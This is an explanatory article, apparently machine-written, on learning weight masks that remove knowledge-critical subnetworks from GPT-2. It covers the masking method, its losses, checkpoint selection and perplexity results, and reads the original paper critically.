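# Weight masks that isolate subnetworks critical to individual facts in language models

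## Facts, weights and the idea of removing a subnetwork

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The facts it can reproduce depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers, learned during training, by which it multiplies its inputs. A weight mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that marks some of the weights for removal. Researchers use masks to find out whether a particular fact depends on a small share of the weights. They set the marked weights to zero, then check whether the model stops completing "A chart is a ..." with "map" but still completes other sentences as well as it did before.

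Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues at EPFL gave the method its present form in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current systems. They hypothesized that a limited subset of a model's parameters encodes any given piece of relational knowledge. Such a subset is a knowledge-critical subnetwork if removing it suppresses the chosen facts (the target facts) but barely changes the model's predictions on other facts (the control facts) or its general language ability.

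### From a fact to a number

A relational fact is a triplet of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (chart, IsA, map). Bayazit and colleagues took their triplets from WordNet, a public lexical database that arranges the senses of English words in a hierarchy, and ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday associations with entries such as (vegetarian, NotDesires, meat). They use a template to turn each triplet into a sentence, such as "A chart is a map", and withhold the last word. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. Because the researchers kept only triplets whose tail is a single token, they need just one probability per fact.

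Whether a model "has" a fact depends heavily on how the template words it. For each triplet, Bayazit and colleagues tried several templates and kept the one on which the model was most confident, which produced sentences such as "A chart is a map" and "Representation is a kind of creation". The smallest GPT-2 did worse on other wordings of the same facts, by a factor of more than ten on their main measure.

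Three measures describe how firmly the model holds the fact. The probability of the correct word is the simplest. Its rank is its position when all tokens stand in order of probability, with 1 as the best. Perplexity summarises a set of $N$ facts in one number, where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct word for fact $i$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.25 for one fact and 0.01 for another. The negative logarithms are about 1.39 and 4.61, and their average is 3.00. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, 20, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. If removing some weights lowers both probabilities a hundredfold, to 0.0025 and 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 2,000. It would also rise to 2,000 if the first probability stayed at 0.25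 and the second fell to 0.000001. The model would then have lost the second fact and kept the first intact, with the first fact's correct word still no lower than fourth place. The average perplexity is the same in both cases, which is a reason to look at ranks and at single facts as well.

Before any removal, the models predicted these facts only modestly well. GPT-2 small had an average perplexity between 52 and 300 on the seven sets of WordNet facts. On a set of twelve facts around the word "representation", its perplexity was 211, compared with 85 for the largest GPT-2. The average rank of the correct word in GPT-2 small was about 45 on the WordNet targets and 291 on those from ConceptNet. A few very bad cases can worsen an average rank considerably, so the correct word may have ranked much higher for many facts. Still, the masks in these experiments may often suppress a tendency towards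 the correct word rather than an answer the model would have output.

### The parts of a transformer that a mask touches

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar blocks, with twelve in the smallest version. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a stream of vectors. Each token in the prompt starts as a vector, a row of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each block computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. After the last block, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities.

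A block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "A chart is a", the prediction depends on the vector at the last word, so information about "chart" has to reach that position. Several attention heads run in parallel, and each has four matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vectors at that position and all earlier ones into keys. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The value matrix determines what the head takes from each position, and the output matrix turns the combined result into the vector the head adds to the stream.

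The feed-forward network works on each position separately and has two matrices with a non-linear function $g$ between them:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The incoming weights of neuron $u$, the column $w_{\text{in},u}$, determine what input activates it. Its outgoing weights, the row $w_{\text{out},u}$, are the vector it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation $n_u$. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per block, each with 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights.

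Zeroing one weight has a much smaller effect than zeroing a neuron. If one incoming weight becomes zero, the neuron no longer responds to one of the 768 numbers in its input, but it still responds to the other 767, and its outgoing row is unchanged. Zeroing the whole neuron removes its term from the sum for every prompt, whatever else the neuron contributed to. Bayazit and colleagues tried both weight masks and neuron masks. Each entry in their neuron masks can switch off all the weights in one matrix that multiply the same input unit. In the second feed-forward matrix, those weights are a neuron's entire outgoing row, so switching them off is enough to remove the neuron's term from the sum.

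Neither neuron masks nor weight masks are obviously the right choice. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron takes part in several unrelated behaviours, so a neuron mask may be too coarse to separate one group of facts from another. A weight mask can be more selective, but many weights are redundant, and a mask with millions of free entries can overfit to incidental features of the few facts it was meant to isolate. Bayazit and colleagues concede both points and present the two kinds of mask as complementary.

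### Removal, and what "99% sparse" means

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $m$ the mask, which has a 1 for each weight to be removed and a 0 for each weight to be kept. The removed subnetwork is $m \odot \theta$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the remaining model is $(1-m) \odot \theta$. For example, if the weights are 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1 and the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, the remaining model has weights 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 0. If all four inputs equal 1, their weighted sum drops from 1.5 to 0.4. The weights that stay keep their exact values, whereas fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a trained model, changes them.

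Ablation means removing a part to see what changes. It can show that a behaviour depends on the part, but not that the part could produce the behaviour by itself or that nothing else depends on the part.

Bayazit and colleagues applied their masks only to the attention and feed-forward matrices in the upper half of the model's blocks. They left out the lower half because earlier studies had found basic linguistic features there that knowledge may depend on. They also left out the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the final matrix that produces the scores, the bias terms and the normalisation parameters.

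Sparsity here is the percentage of maskable parameters that the remaining model keeps, so a sparsity of 99% means that the mask removed 1%. In GPT-2 small, the maskable matrices hold about 42 million weights, and 1% of them is still about 420,000. Other work on masks uses sparsity to mean the opposite, the fraction of weights that the mask switches off. Under that convention, a 99% sparse mask would leave only 1% of the maskable weights.

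### How masks came to be applied to facts

Masks on frozen weights began as a way of saving memory. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) adapted an image classifier to new tasks, such as telling apart bird species or painters, without storing a fine-tuned copy for each. It kept the weights frozen and learned which ones to switch off for each task. A mask needs one bit per weight, while the weight itself needs 32, so each new task adds about 3% to the storage. The masked network misclassified 21.0% of the bird images, compared with 21.3% for a separately fine-tuned network. The masks removed 4.5% of the weights for flowers and 34% for paintings.

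One of their side experiments bears directly on facts. They gave a network random weights, then learned a mask for it together with a new final layer. The network identified the correct species, out of 200, in about a third of the bird images, even though the random weights held no information about birds. Choosing which weights to drop is evidently a powerful kind of training, so a mask that produces a behaviour may not have isolated a part of the network that was already responsible for it. The same worry applies to masks that remove a behaviour.

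*Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, by Zhao, Lin and colleagues, brought the technique to language models in 2020. They masked the same six matrices per block in BERT and two related models and compared the results with fine-tuning on eleven tasks. BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews with 93.2% accuracy under a mask and 93.3% after fine-tuning. The gap was larger on a small data set about whether one sentence follows from another, where the related model RoBERTa reached 69.2% with masks and 78.2% with fine-tuning.

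Whereas these studies used masks to get networks to perform well, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used them in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to inspect trained networks. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one part of its task, then inverted the mask to see what the network could do without those weights. One recurrent network had learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. Without the weights for the first pair, it got 2% of the first sums right and practically all of the second, so it had evidently learned the same operation twice, in different places. In image classifiers, removing the weights for a single class hurt mainly that class. Csordás and colleagues also argued for masking weights rather than units, because two functions can pass through the same unit, which they compare to a wire, and still be computed by separate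 weights.

In 2022, Siyu Ren and Kenny Zhu learned coarse subnetworks that encoded large portions of ConceptNet. Bayazit and colleagues, who name this as the work closest to their own, narrowed the target to sets of 11 to 40 triplets. They also trained the inverted mask, so that the procedure searches directly for a small group of weights whose removal damages the target facts and spares the rest.

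Removing a subnetwork can suggest several claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. A jump in perplexity on the training prompts does not establish that the model has forgotten a fact, which might survive under another wording or return after a little more training. Counting the removed weights shows how small the subnetwork is, but the count means little without a comparison to the damage caused by removing the same number of weights at random. A claim of specificity covers everything the mask was supposed to spare, including facts close to the targets that were left out of the control set.

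The strongest claim is that the removed weights are where the model stores the facts. Researchers have made similar claims using other methods, such as knowledge neurons, which identifies individual neurons by scoring their influence, and causal tracing, which restores parts of a disturbed computation to see which ones recover the answer. For masks, experiments on GPT-2 small already cast doubt on this claim. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search on the same facts from different random starting points, the resulting masks shared on average only 3 to 4% of their combined weights.

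## How a mask over weights is learned

A mask can keep or remove each of the 42 million maskable weights in GPT-2 small, so only a tiny fraction of the possible masks could ever be tested. Bayazit and colleagues search for a mask with gradient descent, the procedure that also trains language models. It works by reducing a loss, a number that is lower the closer the outcome is to what the researchers want. Each step computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each trainable number rose slightly, and then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

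GPT-2's weights stay frozen. Each maskable weight gets a new trainable number that determines whether the mask removes it. Learning the mask is difficult because gradient descent works through small changes, while a mask entry can only switch between 0 and 1.

### From a trainable number to a zero or a one

Let $l_i$ be the trainable number for weight $i$. It can take any value, and a higher value makes removal more likely. In each training step the computer turns it into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

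$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \varepsilon_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_i = \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. If the score exceeds 0.5, the mask entry $m_i$ is 1 and the mask removes the weight. Otherwise $m_i$ is 0 and the weight stays.

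The double logarithm produces logistic noise, a bell-shaped distribution that is centred on zero and falls between −3 and 3 about 90% of the time. The chance that the noise lies below any value $x$ is exactly $\sigma(x)$. Since the score exceeds 0.5 precisely when $\varepsilon_i$ is below $l_i$, it follows that

$$P(m_i = 1) = \sigma(l_i)$$

$l_i$ sets how often the weight drops out. It drops out in half of the training steps when $l_i = 0$, in 0.7% of them when $l_i = -5$, and in 99.3% when $l_i = 5$. The temperature affects only how close the scores lie to 0 and 1, not these probabilities.

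For example, a weight with $l_i = -0.20$ has a removal probability of 0.45. At a temperature of 1, random numbers of 0.3 and 0.6 give noise of 0.86 and a score of $\sigma(-1.06) = 0.26$, so the weight stays. Swapping the two numbers gives noise of −0.86 and a score of 0.66, so the weight is removed.

Because of the noise, the search covers many combinations of removed weights. This matters when two weights have the same function and either alone is enough. While both are present, removing one changes almost nothing, so the gradient toward removing either is small. When a random mask drops one of them, the gradient reflects the effect of removing the other.

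Masks can also be learned without noise. The documentation of NeuroSurgeon, a software library for learning masks, describes a deterministic method called continuous sparsification. It multiplies the trainable number by a temperature and passes the product through a sigmoid, which gives a soft mask with values between 0 and 1. Training then raises the temperature until nearly all the values are close to 0 or 1. Bayazit and colleagues divide by the temperature, so raising it has the opposite effect in their method. Another variant, the hard concrete distribution, keeps the noise but stretches the scores to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips them to between 0 and 1, so many entries are exactly 0 or 1 and the rest lie in between. Bayazit and colleagues instead use the threshold from Csordás and colleagues, so the network runs with a binary mask in every training step.

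### The gradient that reaches one weight

A threshold has no useful gradient. If the score moves from 0.26 to 0.27, the mask entry stays at 0 and the loss does not change at all. The remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the threshold when the network computes its predictions and ignores it when the computer works out the gradient. Bayazit and colleagues write it as

$$m_i = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i\right]_{\text{detach}} + s_i$$

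The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5}$ is 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the forward computation, the two $s_i$ terms cancel, so $m_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. "Detach" means that the gradient computation treats the bracket as a constant. Only the last $s_i$ contributes to the gradient, so the derivative of $m_i$ with respect to $s_i$ is 1.

The remaining model uses the weight $\tilde\theta_i = (1-m_i)\,\theta_i$. Let $g_i$ be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde\theta_i$, the same quantity that one would compute to train GPT-2 itself. The chain rule gives

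$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial l_i} = g_i \cdot (-\theta_i) \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}$$

If $\theta_i$ and $g_i$ have the same sign, shrinking the weight towards zero lowers the loss. The gradient on $l_i$ is then negative, so gradient descent raises $l_i$ and makes removal more likely. If the signs differ, gradient descent lowers $l_i$.

Suppose the weight from the example above is 0.8 and $g_i$ is 0.5. With a score of 0.26, $s_i(1-s_i)$ is 0.19, and the gradient on $l_i$ is $-0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.19$, or about −0.077. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises $l_i$ by 0.015, which increases the removal probability from 45.0% to 45.4%. Many steps in the same direction make removal nearly certain.

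The formula also works for a removed weight, because it uses the frozen value $\theta_i$ rather than the zero that currently replaces it, so a removed weight can be restored. But $s_i(1-s_i)$ is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0 or 1. Once the search has nearly settled on keeping or removing a weight, that weight therefore gets only weak gradients, except in occasional steps when the noise brings its score close to the threshold.

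This method is approximate, so a mask has to be tested by actually removing its weights. The product $g_i\theta_i$ uses the slope of the loss at one point to estimate the effect of removing a weight, here a fall of 0.4. Removal takes the weight all the way from 0.8 to 0, and if the loss curves along the way, the actual effect can be quite different. The estimator also treats a mask entry as if it changed smoothly with its score, which researchers accept because it works in practice.

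The noise can also remove weights whose $l_i$ is well below zero. If every weight in GPT-2 small had $l_i = -5$, random draws would remove about 280,000 of them in each training step. At −10, they would remove about 1,900. To keep the model's other abilities intact during training, a search must therefore push most of its 42 million $l_i$ values far below zero.

For neuron masks, all the weights in a group share one trainable number, which reduces the trainable numbers from 42 million to some tens of thousands. The gradient has the same form as before, but with $g_i\theta_i$ summed over the group. The mask therefore removes a neuron only if removing it helps on balance across all its weights.

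### The loss that flattens the targets

Up to this point the method could serve any purpose, and the losses are what direct it at facts. For the target facts, Bayazit and colleagues want the remaining model to be as unsure as possible about the next word. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tells how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The reference is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability $1/V$. If $p_v$ is the remaining model's probability for token $v$, the suppression loss for one prompt is

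$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log p_v$$

The model computes $p_v$ from scores $z_v$, usually called logits, by the formula $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Hence $\log p_v = z_v - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and inserting this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{V}$$

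The gradient on each logit is the model's probability for that token minus the uniform probability, $1/V$. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logits of tokens with probabilities above $1/V$ and raises the logits of those below it. The loss uses the prompt "A chart is a" but not the correct answer, "map". The researchers use the answer only to choose a template and to measure the result.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only four words, so the uniform probability is 0.25. The model continues "A chart is a" with "graph" at a probability of 0.50, "map" at 0.30, "table" at 0.15 and "cheese" at 0.05. The table compares the suppression loss with a simpler alternative that only lowers the log-probability of the correct word, "map". In both cases, the logits take one gradient descent step of size 1.

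| Next word | Probability before | Gradient, suppression loss | Probability after | Gradient, correct word only | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| graph | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.43 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
| map (correct) | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.32 | +0.70 | 0.12 |
| table | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| cheese | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The suppression loss pushes down hardest on "graph", the most likely word, although "graph" is not the answer in the data set. The probability of "map" rises a little because the loss pushes "graph" down more than "map". For small steps, the probability of a word $k$ falls only if $p_k$ exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0.365 here. If the steps continued, all four words would end at 0.25, which is below the starting probability of "map". The alternative lowers the probability of "map" immediately, and most of that probability goes to "graph".

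In the real search, the logits cannot move this freely because the mask changes weights that all prompts share. The table therefore shows the direction in which the search pushes the logits, but not how they move along the way. The same point still applies to GPT-2, especially since the correct word was often far from the model's top prediction before masking. The search suppresses all the words the model was likely to produce after the target prompt, and the fact is removed as part of this.

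This design makes sense because a mask that lowers only the correct word's probability may leave the model answering with a near-synonym or a confident wrong answer. However, a successful mask may have removed something broader than the fact, such as the model's ability to complete that prompt with any sensible noun.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform distribution would give each token a probability of about 0.002% and result in a perplexity of 50,257. For GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues report an average perplexity on the WordNet targets of 162 before removing the subnetwork and about 750 after. The remaining model's predictions are therefore still far from uniform, which is understandable because the other losses conflict with this one.

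### Keeping the rest of the model

The search could satisfy the suppression loss by wrecking the model. Two maintenance losses guard against this. Both compare the remaining model with the original GPT-2 on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{original}} \,\|\, p)$$

One applies to control facts and the other to WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that Bayazit and colleagues cut into chunks of 512 tokens. The gradient on a logit is $p_k - p_k^{\text{original}}$, which has the same form as before but uses the original prediction instead of the uniform one. If the original model gave a word a probability of 0.50 and the remaining model gives it 0.40, the gradient is −0.10 and training pushes the word's probability back up.

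These losses preserve the original model's whole distribution, including its mistakes, regardless of whether its answers are right. This suits an experiment that is meant to change nothing else. As long as the mask removes nothing, the losses are exactly zero, and so is their gradient.

The control facts for WordNet are 9,751 triplets in sentences of the same kind as the targets. The loss on these facts keeps the search from suppressing everything that follows "is a type of". When Bayazit and colleagues left it out, the model also did much worse on the control facts. They excluded any triplet that shares an entity with any of the target sets, so the loss does not directly preserve the facts most closely related to a target.

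The last loss keeps the removed subnetwork small. It is the average removal probability over all $n$ maskable weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(l_i)$$

The gradient of the sparsity loss with respect to each $l_i$ is $\sigma(l_i)(1-\sigma(l_i))/n$, which is always positive, so this loss always pushes towards keeping the weight. A weight stays in the removed subnetwork only if the suppression loss continues to outweigh the sparsity loss and any harm that removal does to the model's performance on the control texts.

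The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain, facts}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain, text}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

Suppose the example weight feeds the logit of "graph" and its input is 2. The suppression gradient on that logit was 0.25, so the gradient on the weight, before multiplication by $\lambda_1$, is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, the value used for $g_i$ above. The maintenance losses also contribute to $g_i$ through other prompts that use the same weight.

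Bayazit and colleagues also tried a loss that, unlike the other four, trains the removed subnetwork to predict the target facts on its own. Used alone, this loss found a very sparse subnetwork whose removal raised perplexity on the target facts, but the model also got worse at predicting the control facts. Adding the loss to the full objective fixed the problem with the control facts, but about 4 percentage points more of the weights were removed. They concluded that a subnetwork that can predict the facts on its own is not necessarily the one the full model relies on for them, so their final method searches only for weights the full model relies on.

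### Settings and trials

Bayazit and colleagues multiply the suppression loss by 1.5 and each maintenance loss by 1. The multiplier for the sparsity loss is 2 for the first half of training, then rises steadily to 3. At that final value, removing one percentage point fewer weights lowers the total loss by 0.03, the same amount as lowering the suppression loss by 0.02.

The learning rate rises linearly to 0.2 over the first tenth of training. This is far higher than the usual rates for a language model's own weights, because the trainable numbers here must change a lot. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a number whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate in each step, even if the gradient is tiny. The sparsity loss can therefore still move these numbers, even though its gradient for a single weight includes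 a factor of one in 42 million.

Training runs for 40,000 steps on GPT-2 small, 50,000 on the medium and large versions and 60,000 on the largest. Each step uses all the target facts and a batch of control material, which for GPT-2 small is 250 facts and ten chunks of WikiText-2. Training on GPT-2 small therefore repeats the WordNet control facts about a thousand times and each target fact 40,000 times. The wording of each target fact never changes, which adds to the risk that the mask overfits to those sentences.

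The paper describes its test of the loss weights as minimal. The test used two target sets and one random seed, and gave one loss at a time a weight of 3 while the others had a weight of 1. The averages for weight masks on GPT-2 small were as follows, with the range in brackets.

| Loss with weight 3 | Weights kept | Rise in target perplexity | Rise in control-fact perplexity | Checkpoints counted as valid |
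|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 96.9% | 17 (−8 to 42) | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Control facts | 97.3% | 81 (59 to 103) | −1.5 | 53.5 |
| Suppression | 98.5% | 12,516 (682 to 24,351) | 0.0 | 145 |

Weighting suppression more heavily gave stronger suppression without measurable harm to the control facts, but it left more weights in place. This supports a suppression weight above 1, although the trial did not include 1.5. Bayazit and colleagues say that more weight on the sparsity loss ensures higher sparsity, but no run in their table raises that weight. In the last row, the two target sets differ by a factor of more than thirty, so the average does not represent either set well.

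### The starting point of the search

Every weight starts with the same removal probability, $\sigma(l_i) = 0.45$. Bayazit and colleagues say that the search is therefore expected to begin with no weights removed, but this does not fit their equation for the scores. With the noise in that equation, each weight is removed with probability 0.45 in the first step, whatever the temperature. In GPT-2 small, this removes about 19 million weights, give or take a few thousand, so starting with none removed is practically impossible.

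The statement is correct if the noise is off, because every weight's score is then below 0.5 and the threshold sets the whole mask to zero. Perhaps the statement describes the mask in an evaluation without noise. The equations and the training appendix do not specify whether the noise is active in the first step or when the researchers measure a finished mask.

A footnote suggests that the search starts from a noisy mask, with nearly half of the maskable weights removed. In it, Bayazit and colleagues write that they did not run their method without the sparsity loss because the search then stagnates at the initial sparsity. This makes sense if nearly half of the weights start out removed, since the sparsity loss would be the main force that restores the unimportant ones. It would be hard to explain if the search started with nothing removed, because the sparsity loss only pushes weights back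 into the model, and leaving it out should make it easier for the search to start removing them.

The two readings describe different searches. If the mask starts empty, the maintenance losses start at zero, and the search removes weights from a working model to reduce the suppression loss. If the mask starts by removing 45% of the upper half's matrices, the model starts badly damaged, and much of the early training repairs it. Some of the weights still missing at the end could then be missing because no loss pushed strongly enough to restore them, rather than because they are critical to the facts.

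In practice the size of the final subnetwork hardly depends on the start. In a trial on GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues varied the initial removal probability:

| Initial removal probability | Weights kept at the end | Rise in target perplexity | Rise in control-fact perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 332 (120 to 545) | 3.7 |
| 0.45 | 99.5% | 1,288 (80 to 2,496) | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 99.4% | 939 (60 to 1,818) | −0.2 |
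| 0.75 | 98.9% | 13,043 (5 to 26,082) | −1.9 |

At 0.75, the first mask removes three quarters of the maskable weights with noise and all of them without it. The search still ended with about 1% removed and the control facts intact, so it can recover from a very damaged model. The learning rate makes this plausible, since a number whose gradient kept the same sign could move from −0.2 to −5 within about 440 of the 40,000 steps, even during the warm-up. The trial does not show whether the different starts led to the same weights. Each average is exactly midway between the two ends of its range, so each row seems to come from only two runs, which is too few to determine which start suppresses the targets best.

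### Which checkpoint counts as the result

The mask at the end of training is not necessarily the one that Bayazit and colleagues report. They save checkpoints, copies of the mask from different moments in training, and look for one that meets three limits on the change in perplexity. If no checkpoint qualifies, they move on to the next row of limits:

| Round | Minimum rise, target facts | Maximum rise, control facts | Maximum rise, WikiText-2 |
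|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 15 | 4 |

The rule allows more damage to the controls only if suppression is also somewhat greater. If no checkpoint passes even the fourth round, the last checkpoint is used. Several checkpoints usually pass, and Bayazit and colleagues do not say how they choose among them. In eight runs with the standard choice of layers, about 104 checkpoints per run met the limits.

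Choosing a checkpoint is normal practice in machine learning, but it affects how the results should be read. The changes on the control facts are small partly because the selection requires it. A run from the first round passes only if the rise is no more than 5, so a low average reflects the best masks the search found more than the typical mask during training. For WordNet, the control results come from 50 validation facts, and the published data statistics list no separate test set. If the same 50 facts also determined which checkpoints passed, the reported damage will be somewhat too low, because the selection favours checkpoints where the model happened to do well on those facts. The target facts are used for training, selection and the main results.

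The minimum rise in perplexity on the target facts is also an absolute number, so its effect depends on the starting perplexity. On the "building" facts, where GPT-2 small starts at a perplexity of 52, a rise of 35 lowers the typical probability of the correct word from 1.9% to 1.2%. On the "magnitude" facts, which start at 300, the same rise lowers it from 0.33% to 0.30%, which is too little to count as forgetting. Most of the reported runs are well above the minimum, so this is a weakness of the criterion more than of the results.

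The fallback has the opposite effect because it includes failed runs in the averages. In the weakest "building" run, the target perplexity rose by only 13, which is below the minimum for every round, so under the stated rule the result must come from the run's last checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues deserve credit for including it.

The fallback was common for neuron masks. In the main experiments, every neuron run on six of the ten target sets damaged the controls more than the fourth round allows. The comparison is therefore between weight masks that mostly passed selection and neuron masks that were often simply the last ones saved. This may exaggerate the difference in damage somewhat, but it can hardly explain all of it, since the neuron searches had the same chance to produce a passing checkpoint and mostly did not.

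## What it means that the model forgets

A claim that a model has forgotten a fact can mean three things. The model may be less confident in the correct word than before. It may give a wrong answer where it used to give the right one. Or it may have lost the fact, so that further training on other material does not bring it back. Lower confidence is the easiest to establish, since it only requires measuring perplexity before and after removing the subnetwork. Most of the evidence from Bayazit and colleagues is of this kind.

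### Ten sets of facts and a random baseline

Bayazit and colleagues built seven target sets from WordNet and three from ConceptNet. For each set, they picked a random starting entry, such as "representation" or "fruit", and followed the database's links for up to three steps. Starting from "fruit", for example, they reached (wine, MadeOf, fruit) and then (champagne, IsA, wine), so the facts in each set are closely related. Each WordNet set has 11 to 19 facts, all stating that one thing is a kind of another. Each ConceptNet set has 36 to 40 facts and mixes 12 to 15 relations. They limited how often the same answer recurs within a set, to make it harder for a mask to succeed by suppressing a few words, but the 19 "location" facts still share only seven answers.

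The mask searches on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) covered all ten sets, with three random seeds each. The searches on GPT-2 medium (345 million), large (774 million) and XL (1.5 billion) covered three of the WordNet sets, with two seeds.

As a baseline for each learned mask, the researchers also removed an equal number of weights at random. They matched the number removed from each module, so if the learned mask removed 3% of the feed-forward weights in the eighth block, the random mask did too. This rules out the possibility that learned masks do more damage only because they remove more weights or concentrate on a sensitive part of the network.

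Training a mask might disturb the target facts whatever the training is for, but a trial without the suppression loss is evidence against this. In that trial, the mask still removed 0.5% of the weights, but perplexity on the target facts fell by 7.

### How far confidence falls in GPT-2 small

Learned masks raised the average perplexity on the WordNet targets by 590.9, compared with 24.3 for random masks. On the ConceptNet targets, learned masks raised it by 636.4 and random masks by 21.0. Random removal therefore doesn't account for most of the rise, but a rise of 590.9 is hard to interpret without the starting perplexity. One divided by the perplexity gives the typical probability of the correct word (strictly, the geometric mean over the facts). The table uses this to convert each set's average perplexity to a probability.

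| Target set | Perplexity before | Average rise (range over three runs) | Typical probability, before → after | Rise with random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 52 | 62 (13 to 114) | 1.93% → 0.88% | 6 |
| communication | 96 | 105 (61 to 166) | 1.04% → 0.50% | 5 |
| change | 110 | 567 (39 to 1,406) | 0.91% → 0.15% | 34 |
| statement | 170 | 153 (54 to 249) | 0.59% → 0.31% | 16 |
| location | 198 | 811 (469 to 1,201) | 0.51% → 0.10% | 19 |
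| representation | 211 | 222 (116 to 334) | 0.47% → 0.23% | 49 |
| magnitude | 300 | 2,217 (1,731 to 2,665) | 0.33% → 0.04% | 42 |
| fruit (ConceptNet) | 382 | 744 (301 to 1,462) | 0.26% → 0.09% | 14 |
| sun (ConceptNet) | 388 | 888 (521 to 1,240) | 0.26% → 0.08% | 29 |
| swimming (ConceptNet) | 518 | 277 (241 to 335) | 0.19% → 0.13% | 20 |

The probability of the right answer roughly halves for "communication" and falls to about an eighth for "magnitude". The "magnitude" set contributes more than half of the total rise in perplexity across the WordNet sets, and without it the average rise would be 320 instead of 591.

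The outcome also depends on the random seed. In the three runs on "change", which used the same model and the same thirteen facts, perplexity rose by 39, 1,406 and about 257 (the last figure is inferred from the reported average). The typical probability therefore fell from 0.91% to 0.67% in the run with the smallest rise and to 0.07% in the run with the largest.

Average log-probabilities are less sensitive to such extremes, and they indicate a real but smaller effect than the perplexities suggest. By this measure, learned masks cut the probability of the correct word to about a third of its former value on WordNet and about two fifths on ConceptNet. Random masks left it at roughly nine tenths on WordNet and practically unchanged on ConceptNet.

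The correct word also fell in rank, by an average of 321 places on WordNet and 636 on ConceptNet, compared with about 12 places on each after random removal. Some runs again showed little effect. The correct word fell by an average of only 0.4 places in one run on "change" and 1.6 in one on "statement". A mask can thus lower the probability of an answer without moving other words ahead of it, as one would expect from a loss that flattens the whole distribution.

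All these figures were measured on the wording on which the model was most confident, which was also the wording used to train the masks. Bayazit and colleagues also tested 20 other wordings for three of the sets. Perplexity rose by 492 for "communication", 685 for "location" and 916 for "representation". These are increases of roughly 15% to 28%, because GPT-2 small starts from an average perplexity of 3,231 on these wordings. On the training wording, the average perplexity of the same three sets more than triples. The suppression therefore carries over to other wordings but is proportionally much weaker, perhaps partly because the model's confidence on them was already low.

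### Larger models

The results for the larger models cover only "communication", "location" and "representation". The first row of the table gives results for GPT-2 small on the same three sets only.

| Model | Average perplexity before | Average rise | Range over runs | Rise with random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 168 | 379 | 61 to 1,201 | 24 |
| Medium | 97 | 256 | −3 to 816 | 32 |
| Large | 101 | 5,780 | 145 to 23,685 | 7 |
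| XL | 75 | 537 | 141 to 884 | 2 |

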